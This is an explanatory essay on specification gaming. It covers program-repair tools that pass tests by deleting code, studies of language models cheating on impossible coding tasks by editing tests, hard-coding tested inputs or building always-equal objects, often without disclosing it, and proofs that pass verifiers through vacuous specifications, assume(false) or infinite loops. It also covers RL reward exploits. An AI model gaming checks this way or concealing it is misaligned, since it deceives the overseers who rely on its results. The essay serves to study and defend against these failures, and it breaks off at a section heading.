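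A better score also doesn't confirm the explanation behind a method, since almost anything that limits overfitting should help when there are only three photographs. *Quantifying and Alleviating Co-Adaptation in Sparse-View 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) attributes the artifacts to Gaussians that become too dependent on one another, and it also improves results by leaving some out at random. Yoon and Kim added their method to six other programs, including ones that use depth estimates or leave out Gaussians, and it improved all six on LLFF. The artifacts may therefore have several causes that operate together.

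## Program repair that passes the tests by deleting or bypassing code

A test suite checks a program on a limited number of inputs, much as photographs show a 3D scene from a limited number of positions. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the result with what the developer expects. The structural constraint is that the program behaves correctly on every input, but the check is only that it passes every test.

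Automated program repair relies on tests to fix faults without a programmer. A repair tool starts with a faulty program, at least one test that exposes the fault, and other tests that the program already passes. It tries small changes to the code, called patches, and reruns the tests until a patch passes them all. Researchers call such a patch plausible, and call it correct only if it fixes the fault.

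### GenProg and the empty list

GenProg (2009) repairs C programs by evolutionary search. It can delete a statement, insert a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or replace one statement with a copy of another. It scores each patch by how many tests the patched program passes. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), GenProg's creators recall that relying on tests alone was controversial but let GenProg work on ordinary software that has no formal specification.

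*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes what happened when MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The tests also needed to check that the output contained the same numbers as the input. Without that condition, a proof checker can accept an empty list too.

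*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs for $8 each. For *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues reran the tests on those patches and read the ones that passed. They did the same for patches from RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which tries to skip patches equivalent to ones it has already tested.

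| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Equivalent to one deletion | Correct | Defects correctly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 | 3 of 105 |

The other 304 GenProg patches failed tests that they had supposedly passed. All were for the image library libtiff or the programming language PHP. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, whatever image it produced. For PHP, the test script was written in PHP, and GenProg's test software ran it with the patched version. A patch that crashed PHP could therefore crash the script too, and the software counted some crashes as passes.

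Better test scripts would have rejected those 304 patches. But 105 of the 110 plausible patches were also wrong, even though they passed every test when the tests ran as the developers intended.

### Why deletion passes

Most of the plausible patches had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or adding an early return or exit. Qi and colleagues found that a test often exposes a fault in a feature that no other test uses, so deleting the feature makes that test pass without making any other test fail.

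Suppose a program should reject images with more than 10,000 rows, but a mistake makes it reject any with more than 1,000. The test suite has nine small images and one with 2,000 rows, so the faulty program passes nine of the ten tests. Correcting the limit makes all ten pass, but so does deleting the size check. The suite can't distinguish the two patches because they behave differently only on images with more than 10,000 rows, and it doesn't include any.

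An edit that passes the tests by deleting or bypassing code gets the same score as the intended repair and is easier to reach. GenProg can delete the size check in one step. To correct the limit, it would have to find a suitable statement elsewhere in the program, because it can't write a new one. The score also gives the search little guidance. Most of the 105 defects came with only one failing test, and for those defects no patch could score between the faulty program and a plausible repair.

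Some of these deletions were dangerous. One libtiff defect was a badly written check for integer overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for the space reserved for it. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole from an earlier version that let remote attackers run code of their choice. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

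### Kali

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair tool that can only remove functionality. It makes an if condition always true or always false, inserts a return statement so that the rest of a function never runs, or deletes a statement. It applies these edits to the 500 statements most likely to be related to the fault and accepts a patch that passes every test.

Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for 3. GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for 2, while AE matched Kali's totals. The more elaborate edits used by GenProg and AE therefore produced no more correct repairs on these defects than deletion alone. Kali also had fewer than 1,700 candidates to search for each defect, while the earlier tools seem to have had tens of thousands.

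*A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues, 2020) uses one of the correct patches as its example. The patch is for `substr_compare`, a PHP function that compares parts of strings. The function contained an if statement that it shouldn't have had, and Kali added `&& !(1)` to the condition. In C, `!(1)` is false and `&&` requires both sides to be true, so the condition is always false and the code inside the if statement never runs. PHP's developers fixed the fault by deleting the if statement, which has the same effect.

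Kali made the same kind of edit to libtiff's overflow check, where it was wrong. The form of such a patch doesn't show whether it is correct, so someone has to know whether the program needs the code that the patch disables.

### When deletion is the right fix

Deletion is clearly right when the code itself is the mistake, as in substr_compare. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues argue that it can also be acceptable when nobody uses what it removes. GenProg repaired a weakness in the directory server OpenLDAP by removing a faulty loop that handled very large request tags. The patched server accepts tags only up to 127, while the developers' fix also accepts larger ones. But OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice. Requiring every patch to match the developers' own would count this one as wrong, and the researchers consider that standard probably too strict.

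They also describe a web server with a security hole in PHP's function for replacing text. GenProg closed the hole but stopped the function from replacing single characters. When the researchers replayed 12,000 past PHP requests, the share whose response changed was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the hole is severe and no programmer is available, losing a rarely used feature may be better than leaving the server open to attack.

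This argument is reasonable for features, but past traffic is a poor guide to whether a program needs its security checks. The libtiff overflow check matters only when someone sends a malicious file, and a record of ordinary requests may not include one.

A wrong deletion can still help a programmer find the fault. Qi and colleagues don't recommend using Kali to produce finished repairs, but its patches often changed the same line or function as the developers' patches.

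### Java bugs and outdated tests

Later studies of Java programs found similarly low success rates. Ginelli and colleagues compare Arja-Kali and jKali, two Java versions of Kali. In an earlier evaluation on 395 bugs, 3 of Arja-Kali's 65 patches (4.6%) and 4 of jKali's 25 (16%) were correct. In another evaluation, Arja-Kali had reportedly patched 72 of the bugs. When Ginelli and colleagues applied the patches, only 23 worked. Another 46 made the failing test pass but broke other tests, apparently because Arja-Kali had run only part of the test suite. The remaining 3 were missing from the published files.

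They chose jKali for their own study of nearly 2,000 failed builds (automatic attempts to compile and test a program) from 674 Java projects. They conclude that removing code is often not enough to fix a bug, but that a plausible deletion can reveal a problem in the tests. For example, if a developer changes a feature but forgets to update its test, a patch that removes the change makes the test pass again, even though the new code was right.

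### Tests that contradict the instructions

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) create such contradictions to see how language models respond. They use 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming exercises, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real open-source projects. In the "one-off" version of a task, they change the expected answer in one test. In the "conflicting" version, they add a copy of a test with a different expected answer, so the two tests contradict each other.

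For example, a model might have to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires the function to reject 7. In the main experiments, the model's instructions are to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. Any pass therefore means the model violated the specification or tampered with the tests.

In these tasks, no program can satisfy both the specification and the tests, so the pass rate measures how often a model cheats when it can't pass honestly. A model may cheat more or less often on tasks it could solve honestly.

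GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 48% and o3 on 39%. On the conflicting ones, GPT-5 cheated on 54%, Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. Rates were generally lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off tasks and 1% of the conflicting ones, though o3 cheated on 33% of the conflicting ones.

The models used four kinds of edit. Some changed the tests, despite being told not to. Others added a special case for the tested input, which could be `if x == 7: return False` in the prime-number example. Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed one pair of contradictory tests by counting calls to a function and returning a different answer the second time. When a test required one error code to equal two different strings, GPT-5 defined a new type of object that compares as equal to any string.

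On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of theirs.

### Newer models

All of these models have since been replaced. In November 2026, Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran the LiveCodeBench tasks on current Claude models.

| Model | One-off tasks passed | Conflicting tasks passed |
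|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (6%) | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3%) | 0 of 60 |

Every pass relied on a special case. No model passed by editing a test, although the setup allowed it. The conflicting tasks would have required a more elaborate workaround, because one special case can't return two answers for the same input. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from the 2025 LiveCodeBench tests, because the models here had tools and three submissions, while those tests allowed no tools and up to ten submissions.

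Repeated failure doesn't seem to explain the special cases. Ghosh counted 55 cheats across all the runs in this study, including some runs with a warning about monitoring. In 16 of them, the model wrote the special case into its first version of the program, before running any test. The number of failed test runs in a row predicted cheating no better than chance. The models could read the test file, and many apparently fitted the program to it from the start.

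*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this kind of experiment because a model may conclude that the task is broken and openly repair it. Ghosh's results partly support this criticism. When asked for a final report, the models disclosed the special case in all 55 instances. Without that request, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 disclosed it in none of their 52 instances.

Anthropic tests its Claude models on its own set of impossible coding problems. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on 45.0%, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the company's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview. When instructed not to cheat, Mythos Preview still cheated on 20.0% and Opus 4.6 on 37.5%.

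### Instructions and a way to stop

Prompt wording had a much larger effect in some of the 2025 tests. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The loosest asked for a program that followed the specification and passed all the tests, and GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. They still did when the prompt no longer asked them to pass all the tests. The strictest prompt told the models to stop if they found a flawed test and not to fit the code to it. Under that prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time under a loose prompt and 54% under a strict one.

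Ghosh found that adding one sentence changed how often Sonnet 5.5 cheated. On the same 60 one-off tasks, it cheated 22 times with no addition, 8 times when told that an AI would review the session, 6 times when told that a person would review the work, and 6 times when told only that the session was recorded. It cheated once when instructed not to write special cases for tests. The model did equally well on the original, solvable tasks in every condition. However, Phan and colleagues found that general reminders to work honestly don't reliably prevent cheating across a wider range of tasks, and one reminder made Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat more.

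Another way to reduce cheating is to let models flag a task for a person instead of completing it. When Zhong and colleagues added this option to the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but the option had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

### Read-only, hidden and stronger tests

Making the tests read-only prevents a model from passing by editing them. In the 2025 experiments, this helped most with models such as Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, and the models still did well on the original tasks. It doesn't prevent a model from writing special cases into the code, so it would have stopped none of the 55 cheats that Ghosh recorded.

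Hiding the tests stops a model from copying the expected answers into its program. It reduced cheating on the impossible SWE-bench tasks to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Hidden tests offer less protection against deletion. GenProg used only the results of its tests, yet its deletions passed because the tests didn't exercise the deleted code.

A model can also bypass the work by looking for an existing fix, since many test tasks come from faults that developers repaired long ago. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, hid the tests and removed the later versions of the code, but nearly every model still searched for the answer on some of the hardest tasks. Kimi K3 looked for the existing fix in 53% of CheatBench's software tasks, while GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-6 Sol's average cheating rate across all ten of CheatBench's categories was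 still 72%, so a clean record on this measure doesn't guarantee honesty elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.8's score on one set of repair tasks fell from 91.2% to 82.0% when Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tested it under stricter conditions.

Stronger tests can reject patches that delete needed code, but they help only if the optimizer can find the intended repair. Qi and colleagues corrected the faulty test scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and reran GenProg. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, and all 13 patches were wrong. After they added tests to expose those patches too, GenProg produced none.

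One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely have built a correct patch. A later tool, SPR, can generate a wider range of edits, including correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects. GenProg's edits include only 3 of those patches. Prophet, a related tool, learns from past human repairs which patches are likely to be correct and tries those first. It correctly fixed 14 of the defects, compared with GenProg's 2.

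## Verified programs that prove almost nothing

A program can pass many tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Formal verification is meant to remove this limitation. A developer writes a specification, which states in a formal language what the program should do, and a tool called a verifier checks a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification on every allowed input. The structural constraint is still that the program behaves correctly on every input, but the check is now whether the verifier accepts the proof.

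Writing these proofs takes experts a long time, so until recently few programs had them. Language models can now write many of the proofs, and some developers train models using the verifier's result as a reward.

### A proof in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny method returns the larger of two numbers:

```
method Larger(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  requires a >= 0 && b >= 0
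  ensures m >= a && m >= b
{
  if a > b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition that limits the method to non-negative numbers. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which must hold whenever the method finishes. The proof has two cases. If a is greater than b, the result is a, which is at least as large as both numbers. Otherwise the result is b, which is also at least as large as both. Dafny sends such cases to an automated solver, so the programmer doesn't have to write out the proof. For programs with loops, the programmer usually has to add more, such as an invariant, which is a statement that holds before and after every pass through the loop.

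If a programmer replaces the body with `m := a + b`, Dafny accepts that too, because it checks only the written specification, and the sum of two non-negative numbers is at least as large as each of them. Given 3 and 5, the method now returns 8. Adding the line `ensures m == a || m == b` would make Dafny reject this body.

### An empty list that passes for a sorted one

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications and asked language models to write a program and a proof for each, a task they call vericoding. The specifications are in Dafny, Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and Lean, where authors usually build proofs step by step. The nine models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it.

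One Lean task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. For example, the list 5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123 should become 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123. The specification has two clauses:

- For every number x, x is in the result exactly when x is in the input and the result contains x exactly once.
- The result is in ascending order.

A model wrote a program that returns an empty list for every input, and Lean accepted the proof that came with it. GenProg's empty list had only passed a set of tests.

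For x = 5, the left side of the first clause, that 5 is in the result, is false because the result is empty. The right side is also false because, although 5 is in the input, it doesn't appear exactly once in the result. The clause holds because both sides have the same truth value, and the same reasoning works for every other number. The second clause holds because an empty list has nothing out of order.

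The first clause lets the result leave out any number, because both sides of the clause are false for a missing number. Any selection from the input without repeats is therefore acceptable. The example contains six different numbers, so 2⁶ = 64 sorted lists satisfy the specification, and only one is the intended answer.

The correct specification says that, for every integer x, x is in the result exactly when it is in the input, and the result contains x at most once. The empty list fails this at x = 5, which is in the input but not in the result. If the specification said "exactly once" instead, no program could satisfy it, because every integer would have to appear in the result, including those missing from the input.

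A program that sorts the list and removes duplicates also satisfies the faulty specification, but its proof has to cover both steps. Returning the empty list is easier because the proof takes only a few lines. The task file includes the example above as a test, which the empty list would fail, but the test is written as a comment.

Other specifications in the benchmark were weaker still. One specification for convolution, a way of combining two lists of numbers, required only that the result have the right length. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful solutions for each language and source, and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language. They note that these are still valid tasks, although different from the ones intended. That view is reasonable for measuring how well a model writes proofs, but not for someone who needs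 a program that sorts a list.

### Training a model on the verifier's verdict

In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using the verifier as a source of reward. The tasks were programming problems translated into Dafny, 618 for training and 265 for validation. A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if it changed the specification or turned off verification.

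The average reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Since an unverified program earns at most 0.1, between 53% and 58% of the programs must have verified at that point. With further training, the validation reward fell to 0.539 while the training reward reached 0.752, a sign of overfitting.

Tan then read the outputs logged for five of the validation tasks. The programs had become short and repetitive, and two kinds of shortcut stood out.

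In a task about packing cowbells, the only postcondition was `result >= 0`. The model wrote `result := 0`, which satisfies the specification but doesn't solve the problem.

In a task about the remaining area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that calculates a × b − a − b + 1. The postcondition required the result to equal the helper's value, and the model just called the helper.

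Unlike the cowbell program, which gives wrong answers, the farm program is always right if its helper is. Someone who only wants the farm's area has no reason to object, but Tan does, because the training was meant to teach the model to devise algorithms, and copying a supplied answer doesn't teach that. Whether calling the helper violates the intent therefore depends on whether the intent is a correct program or a more capable model.

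Bursuc and colleagues partly prevent this kind of copying by marking helpers as "ghost" functions, which a specification can use but a running program can't call.

Five tasks are enough to show that the shortcuts occurred, but they are less than 2% of the validation set. We can't tell from them how much of the 0.581 came from faulty specifications.

### Filtering the tasks

Tan started again from all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark to remove the faulty specifications. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task from 0 to 3 on difficulty, on how faithfully the specification matched the written problem, and on how much of the solution it leaked. Tan kept 1,149 nontrivial tasks whose specifications were faithful and leaked little or none of the solution.

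The first run had used only tasks from a collection called APPS. These did worst in the filtering, with 29% surviving, compared with 58% of the tasks from other sources. The first run also seems to have included tasks that the benchmark's quality checks had rejected, because it used 883 tasks, the number of APPS tasks Bursuc and colleagues had before those checks reduced the total to 677.

Training on the filtered tasks went much less smoothly. The reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 after 120 steps, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The training reward fell as well, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. The thesis describes the final result as a 9.7% pass rate, but the true rate could be lower, because the average reward would also be about 0.097 if nearly every program compiled and none verified.

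The drop from 0.581 to 0.247 doesn't measure how much the first model had relied on shortcuts, because filtering also changed the mix of sources and removed easy tasks, and Tan changed the model's answer format at the same time.

The training method itself helps explain why learning became harder. It compares eight attempts at the same task and learns from the differences in their rewards. If each attempt verifies with probability p, and only verification earns a reward, the chance that the eight attempts include both successes and failures is

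1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is 99% when p is 0.5 but only 8% when p is 0.01. Weak specifications let an untrained model succeed occasionally, so it had something to learn from. Without them, the reward matched the intent more closely but was much rarer. This explains slow learning better than it explains the decline after step 120.

In a later experiment, Tan gave a larger model up to four attempts at each task and showed it the verifier's error messages between attempts. By the end of training, it solved 31% of the held-out tasks. The error messages may not explain this result, since the model and the reward had also changed, and 87 of the 90 successes in the validation logs came on the first attempt.

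### Accepted with no postcondition

A specification can also be missing altogether. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) sorts verified programs into three levels. At level 1, the verifier accepts the program. At level 2, the program also has at least one `ensures` clause. At level 3, at least one of these clauses is "bound" to the specification, meaning it names a function or condition defined in a separate specification file.

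They applied these levels to a method that Yue Li and two co-authors published in 2025, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, verifies it and converts it to Python. The new tests used Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks from three sets of programming exercises.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Level 1: accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
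| Level 2: has a postcondition (share of accepted) | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Level 3: bound to the specification (share of accepted) | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The verifier confirmed basic properties of these programs, such as that they always finish, but had no statement about their results to prove.

On HumanEval, 92.6% of the programs still passed the standard tests. But the verifier's result was a poor guide to which programs worked. On LiveCodeBench, it accepted 92.2% of the programs, while only 55.2% passed the tests.

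Vempaty and colleagues warn against treating every unbound proof as empty. A postcondition can state the whole requirement without naming anything in another file. The `Larger` method would fail level 3 even with both of its `ensures` lines, which together fully define the larger number. But a clause that names an always-true condition would pass.

They also consider the prompt's format a plausible cause of the gap. The example in the prompt ends with `expect` statements instead of a postcondition. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs, so they are in effect tests, and the model copied the format. The level 3 rate hardly changed between easier and harder exercises, which fits this explanation. But Vempaty and colleagues tried only one prompt and one model, so they can't say how much of the gap the prompt caused. Repeating the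 experiment with a bound postcondition in the example would help settle this.

### Bound proofs that still fail

Vempaty and colleagues also built VCG, a system that rejects any component below level 3. In an early audit, before they added this rule, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted were below level 3.

Even with the rule, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust tasks, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. A weak specification is one possible reason. For example, a program that should return the largest number in a list might have a postcondition named `MaxCorrect` that requires only a non-negative result. Returning 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would satisfy it. The failures could also come from the conversion to Rust or from mistakes in the tests, and the researchers didn't separate these causes.

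Another result suggests that weak specifications are common even when the program works. On the second set of tasks, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the tests. Vempaty and colleagues then checked whether the programs' preconditions were right and whether their postconditions rejected known wrong answers. Only 535 (41%) also passed these checks.

### Statements that replace a proof

Verifiers also let authors declare a fact without proving it. This is useful for facts about hardware or outside libraries, which the verifier can't examine, but a model can use such declarations to skip the proof it was supposed to write. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) lists the main declarations of this kind in Verus. The table adds equivalents from Dafny and Lean that Bursuc and colleagues or Vempaty and colleagues mention.

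| Statement | Tool | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `assume` | Verus, Dafny | Treats the stated fact as true |
| `admit` | Verus | Accepts the current goal |
| `external_body` | Verus | Accepts a function's postcondition without checking its code |
| `axiom` | Verus, Dafny | Accepts a statement without a proof |
| `{:verify false}` | Dafny | Turns off verification for part of the program |
| `sorry` | Lean | Fills the place of a missing proof |

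The most powerful of these is `assume(false)`. In logic, anything follows from a false statement, so the verifier accepts every later claim in that part of the program.

Strelbytska and colleagues reject such proofs with two automatic checks. One compares the structure of the finished file with that of the original task and allows additions to the proof but no changes to the problem. The other rejects any assumption statement that wasn't in the task. A simple text search can miss these statements because a model could import `admit` under the name `shh` or hide `assume(false)` inside a macro, a shorthand that expands into other code.

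*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes cheating by language models that were generating millions of Verus programs as training data. Most often, the models changed the specification. In one case, a model deleted the word `ensures`, which turned the postconditions into preconditions, so the facts to be proved became assumptions. To catch such changes, the researchers compared fingerprints of each function's specification before and after the model's edits.

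In another case, a model added an infinite loop just before the program returned its result. A postcondition applies only when a program finishes, so a program that never finishes can't violate it. Verus now requires evidence that every loop ends.

The researchers found that smaller models were especially prone to cheating. They warn that a model trained on its own verified output will cheat more and more unless developers filter out the cheating proofs.

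Such checks can catch invalid proofs but not weak specifications. Tan's first run rejected programs that changed the specification or used the most obvious assumption statements, but the model still earned full reward for `result := 0`.

A proof can also be empty because the system it describes can't do anything. Strelbytska and colleagues asked a model to prove that a protocol for choosing a leader among several computers never produces two leaders in the same term. The model eventually did, but the description of the protocol contained contradictory conditions, so with two or more computers, none could become a candidate and no leader could be chosen. Also requiring that the computers eventually choose a leader exposes the error, because this protocol fails that requirement.

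### Testing the specification

Proofs are becoming easier to find, so the quality of the specification matters more. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each solved all 40 tasks in tests by Strelbytska and colleagues. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a large collection of real Java faults. It treats how to measure whether a specification is good enough as an open question.

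Testing whether a specification accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones is more practical than comparing it with a reference answer. Comparison doesn't work well because the same requirement can be written in many ways. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a set of tasks for evaluating postconditions, avoids it for this reason.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives each postcondition two scores. The first is the share of known correct outputs that the postcondition accepts. The second is the share of altered outputs that it rejects, using up to five altered versions of each correct output. A postcondition that is always true scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

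For the `Larger` method with inputs 3 and 5, the correct output is 5. If the altered outputs are 0, 4, 6, 8 and −5, the original postcondition rejects 0, 4 and −5 but accepts 6 and 8, so its second score is 0.6. With the added line, the postcondition rejects all five and scores 1.

The score depends on which alterations are chosen. The faulty sorting specification would reject a list with two numbers swapped or one number repeated, but it would accept a list with a number missing. If the altered outputs never left out a number, the specification would get a perfect score.

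*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) uses the verifier to test specifications. When one Dafny method calls another, the verifier relies on the called method's postcondition and ignores its code. A test can therefore call `Larger(3, 5)` and assert that the result is 5. With the original postcondition, the verifier can establish only that the result is at least 5, so the assertion fails even though the code is correct.

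In experiments on 110 programs, this exposed weak postconditions written by Claude Opus 4.5 for methods that had already passed verification. The researchers also added statements that should fail, such as a call that breaks a precondition. If the verifier accepts one, the specification is wrong, and the model has to try again.

An even simpler test is whether a task verifies before anyone has written a proof. Strelbytska and colleagues removed tasks that the verifier accepted with an empty proof. In one of their two sets of translated tasks, they discarded 1,235 of 13,608 as trivial or vacuous.

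Most of these methods test the specification on a limited number of examples, which is the problem formal verification was meant to solve. They can still be effective, because a weak specification often accepts wrong answers on almost any input. A single example with a positive answer is enough to expose `result >= 0`. A requirement that matters only in rare cases is harder to test, and if the same model writes both the specification and the examples, it may leave that requirement out of both.

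## Robots and game agents that meet a visual or geometric condition without doing the task

A specification such as `result >= 0` leaves out most of what the programmer wanted, and so can a reward in reinforcement learning. A designer may want a robot to place one brick on another, or a game-playing agent to make a long journey through a game world. The reward usually depends on something simpler, such as the height of a point, the pixels on a screen or a person's opinion of a short clip.

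Rewarding an agent only for finishing the task often fails, because an agent that starts by acting at random may never finish and so never get a reward to learn from. Designers therefore add shaping rewards, which are smaller rewards for progress.

### New screens in Pokémon Red

*AI Finds A Way* includes an account by Peter Whidden, who trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions in the game before it earns a significant reward, such as a badge for defeating a gym leader, so Whidden tried rewarding exploration.

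His program shrank each screen and compared it with a collection of earlier ones. If the nearest match differed by more than a set threshold, the program rewarded the agent and added the new screen to the collection.

The agent soon left the starting room but then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and walking characters together kept producing screens that counted as new. The agent could earn rewards much more easily by watching them than by traveling to the next town.

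Suppose the flowers have 2 positions, the water has 4, and two characters can each stand in 10 places. The agent can then see 2 × 4 × 10 × 10 = 800 different screens without going anywhere. Suppose also that any two of these screens differ by 10 to 60 pixels, while walking to an unfamiliar place changes 300. If the threshold is 5 pixels, the agent gets a reward for all 800 screens. Raising it to 100 limits the reward to the first of them but still rewards the agent for reaching new places.

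Whidden raised the threshold, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. This worked because the animations changed the picture less than travel did. If the threshold were too high, new places that look like old ones, such as a second house with the same furniture, would also not count as new.

Researchers call this kind of trap the "noisy TV" problem. An agent that registered only the presence of flowers, not their exact pixels, would have avoided this one, but *AI Finds A Way* warns that such an agent may find another endless source of novelty in what it does register. Whidden also contributed to a later agent, described in *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), that plays the game up to the end of Cerulean City.

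### A brick turned upside down

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. Agents that started with both bricks on the table and earned a reward only for stacking never learned the task, so the researchers added rewards for earlier stages. At each step, an agent could earn 0.125 for having its fingers near the brick, 0.25 for grasping it, or 1 for having stacked it.

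The program counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, which the researchers thought was possible only if the arm was holding it. But one version measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, so the agent earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

Popov and colleagues don't identify the point. In a better-known account, *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues identify it as the brick's bottom face and describe the reward as depending on that face's height. Krakovna later corrected the description of the reward in a comment, saying that the agent received a fixed reward once the face was above 3 cm. If the reward had kept rising with height, placing the brick upside down on top of the other one would have earned more than flipping it. With a fixed reward, extra height earned nothing, like extra width in the vessel example.

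Flipping the brick earned less than stacking, but like GenProg's deletions, it was easier to find. Even if the agent received 0.25 at every step, flipping would earn only 37.5 per attempt, while agents that reliably stacked the bricks earned more than 100.

Some agents grasped the brick properly but didn't stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. If a failed attempt to stack earns no further reward, letting go is worthwhile only when stacking succeeds more than 25% of the time. An agent just learning to stack will usually do worse than that.

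Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller description of the goal, in which the brick's top face is above its bottom face and the bottom face is aligned with the top of the other brick. Popov and colleagues also removed the need for intermediate rewards by starting each attempt partway through a successful one, produced by a controller that could already do the task. The agents then learned to stack from the stacking reward alone, within a million steps.

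### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards are certain to leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

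Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. When γ is 1, the extra reward equals the increase in potential.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem this formula solves with a bicycle that has to pass through a row of four positions to reach a goal. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and the final move to the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each move between positions toward the goal.

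The direct route now earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this forever without reaching the goal. In a real case from 1998 that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward a goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. It rode in circles around its starting point.

Now suppose the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Moving forward still earns an extra 3, but moving back loses 3. The round trip therefore costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer added anything. The same cancellation occurs in a longer loop through states A, B and C:

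[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

When γ is below 1, the extra rewards around a single loop don't cancel exactly. But over an endless path, their discounted sum is −Φ(start) if the potentials are bounded. This sum doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of shaping reward may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

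### Which rewards an agent can farm

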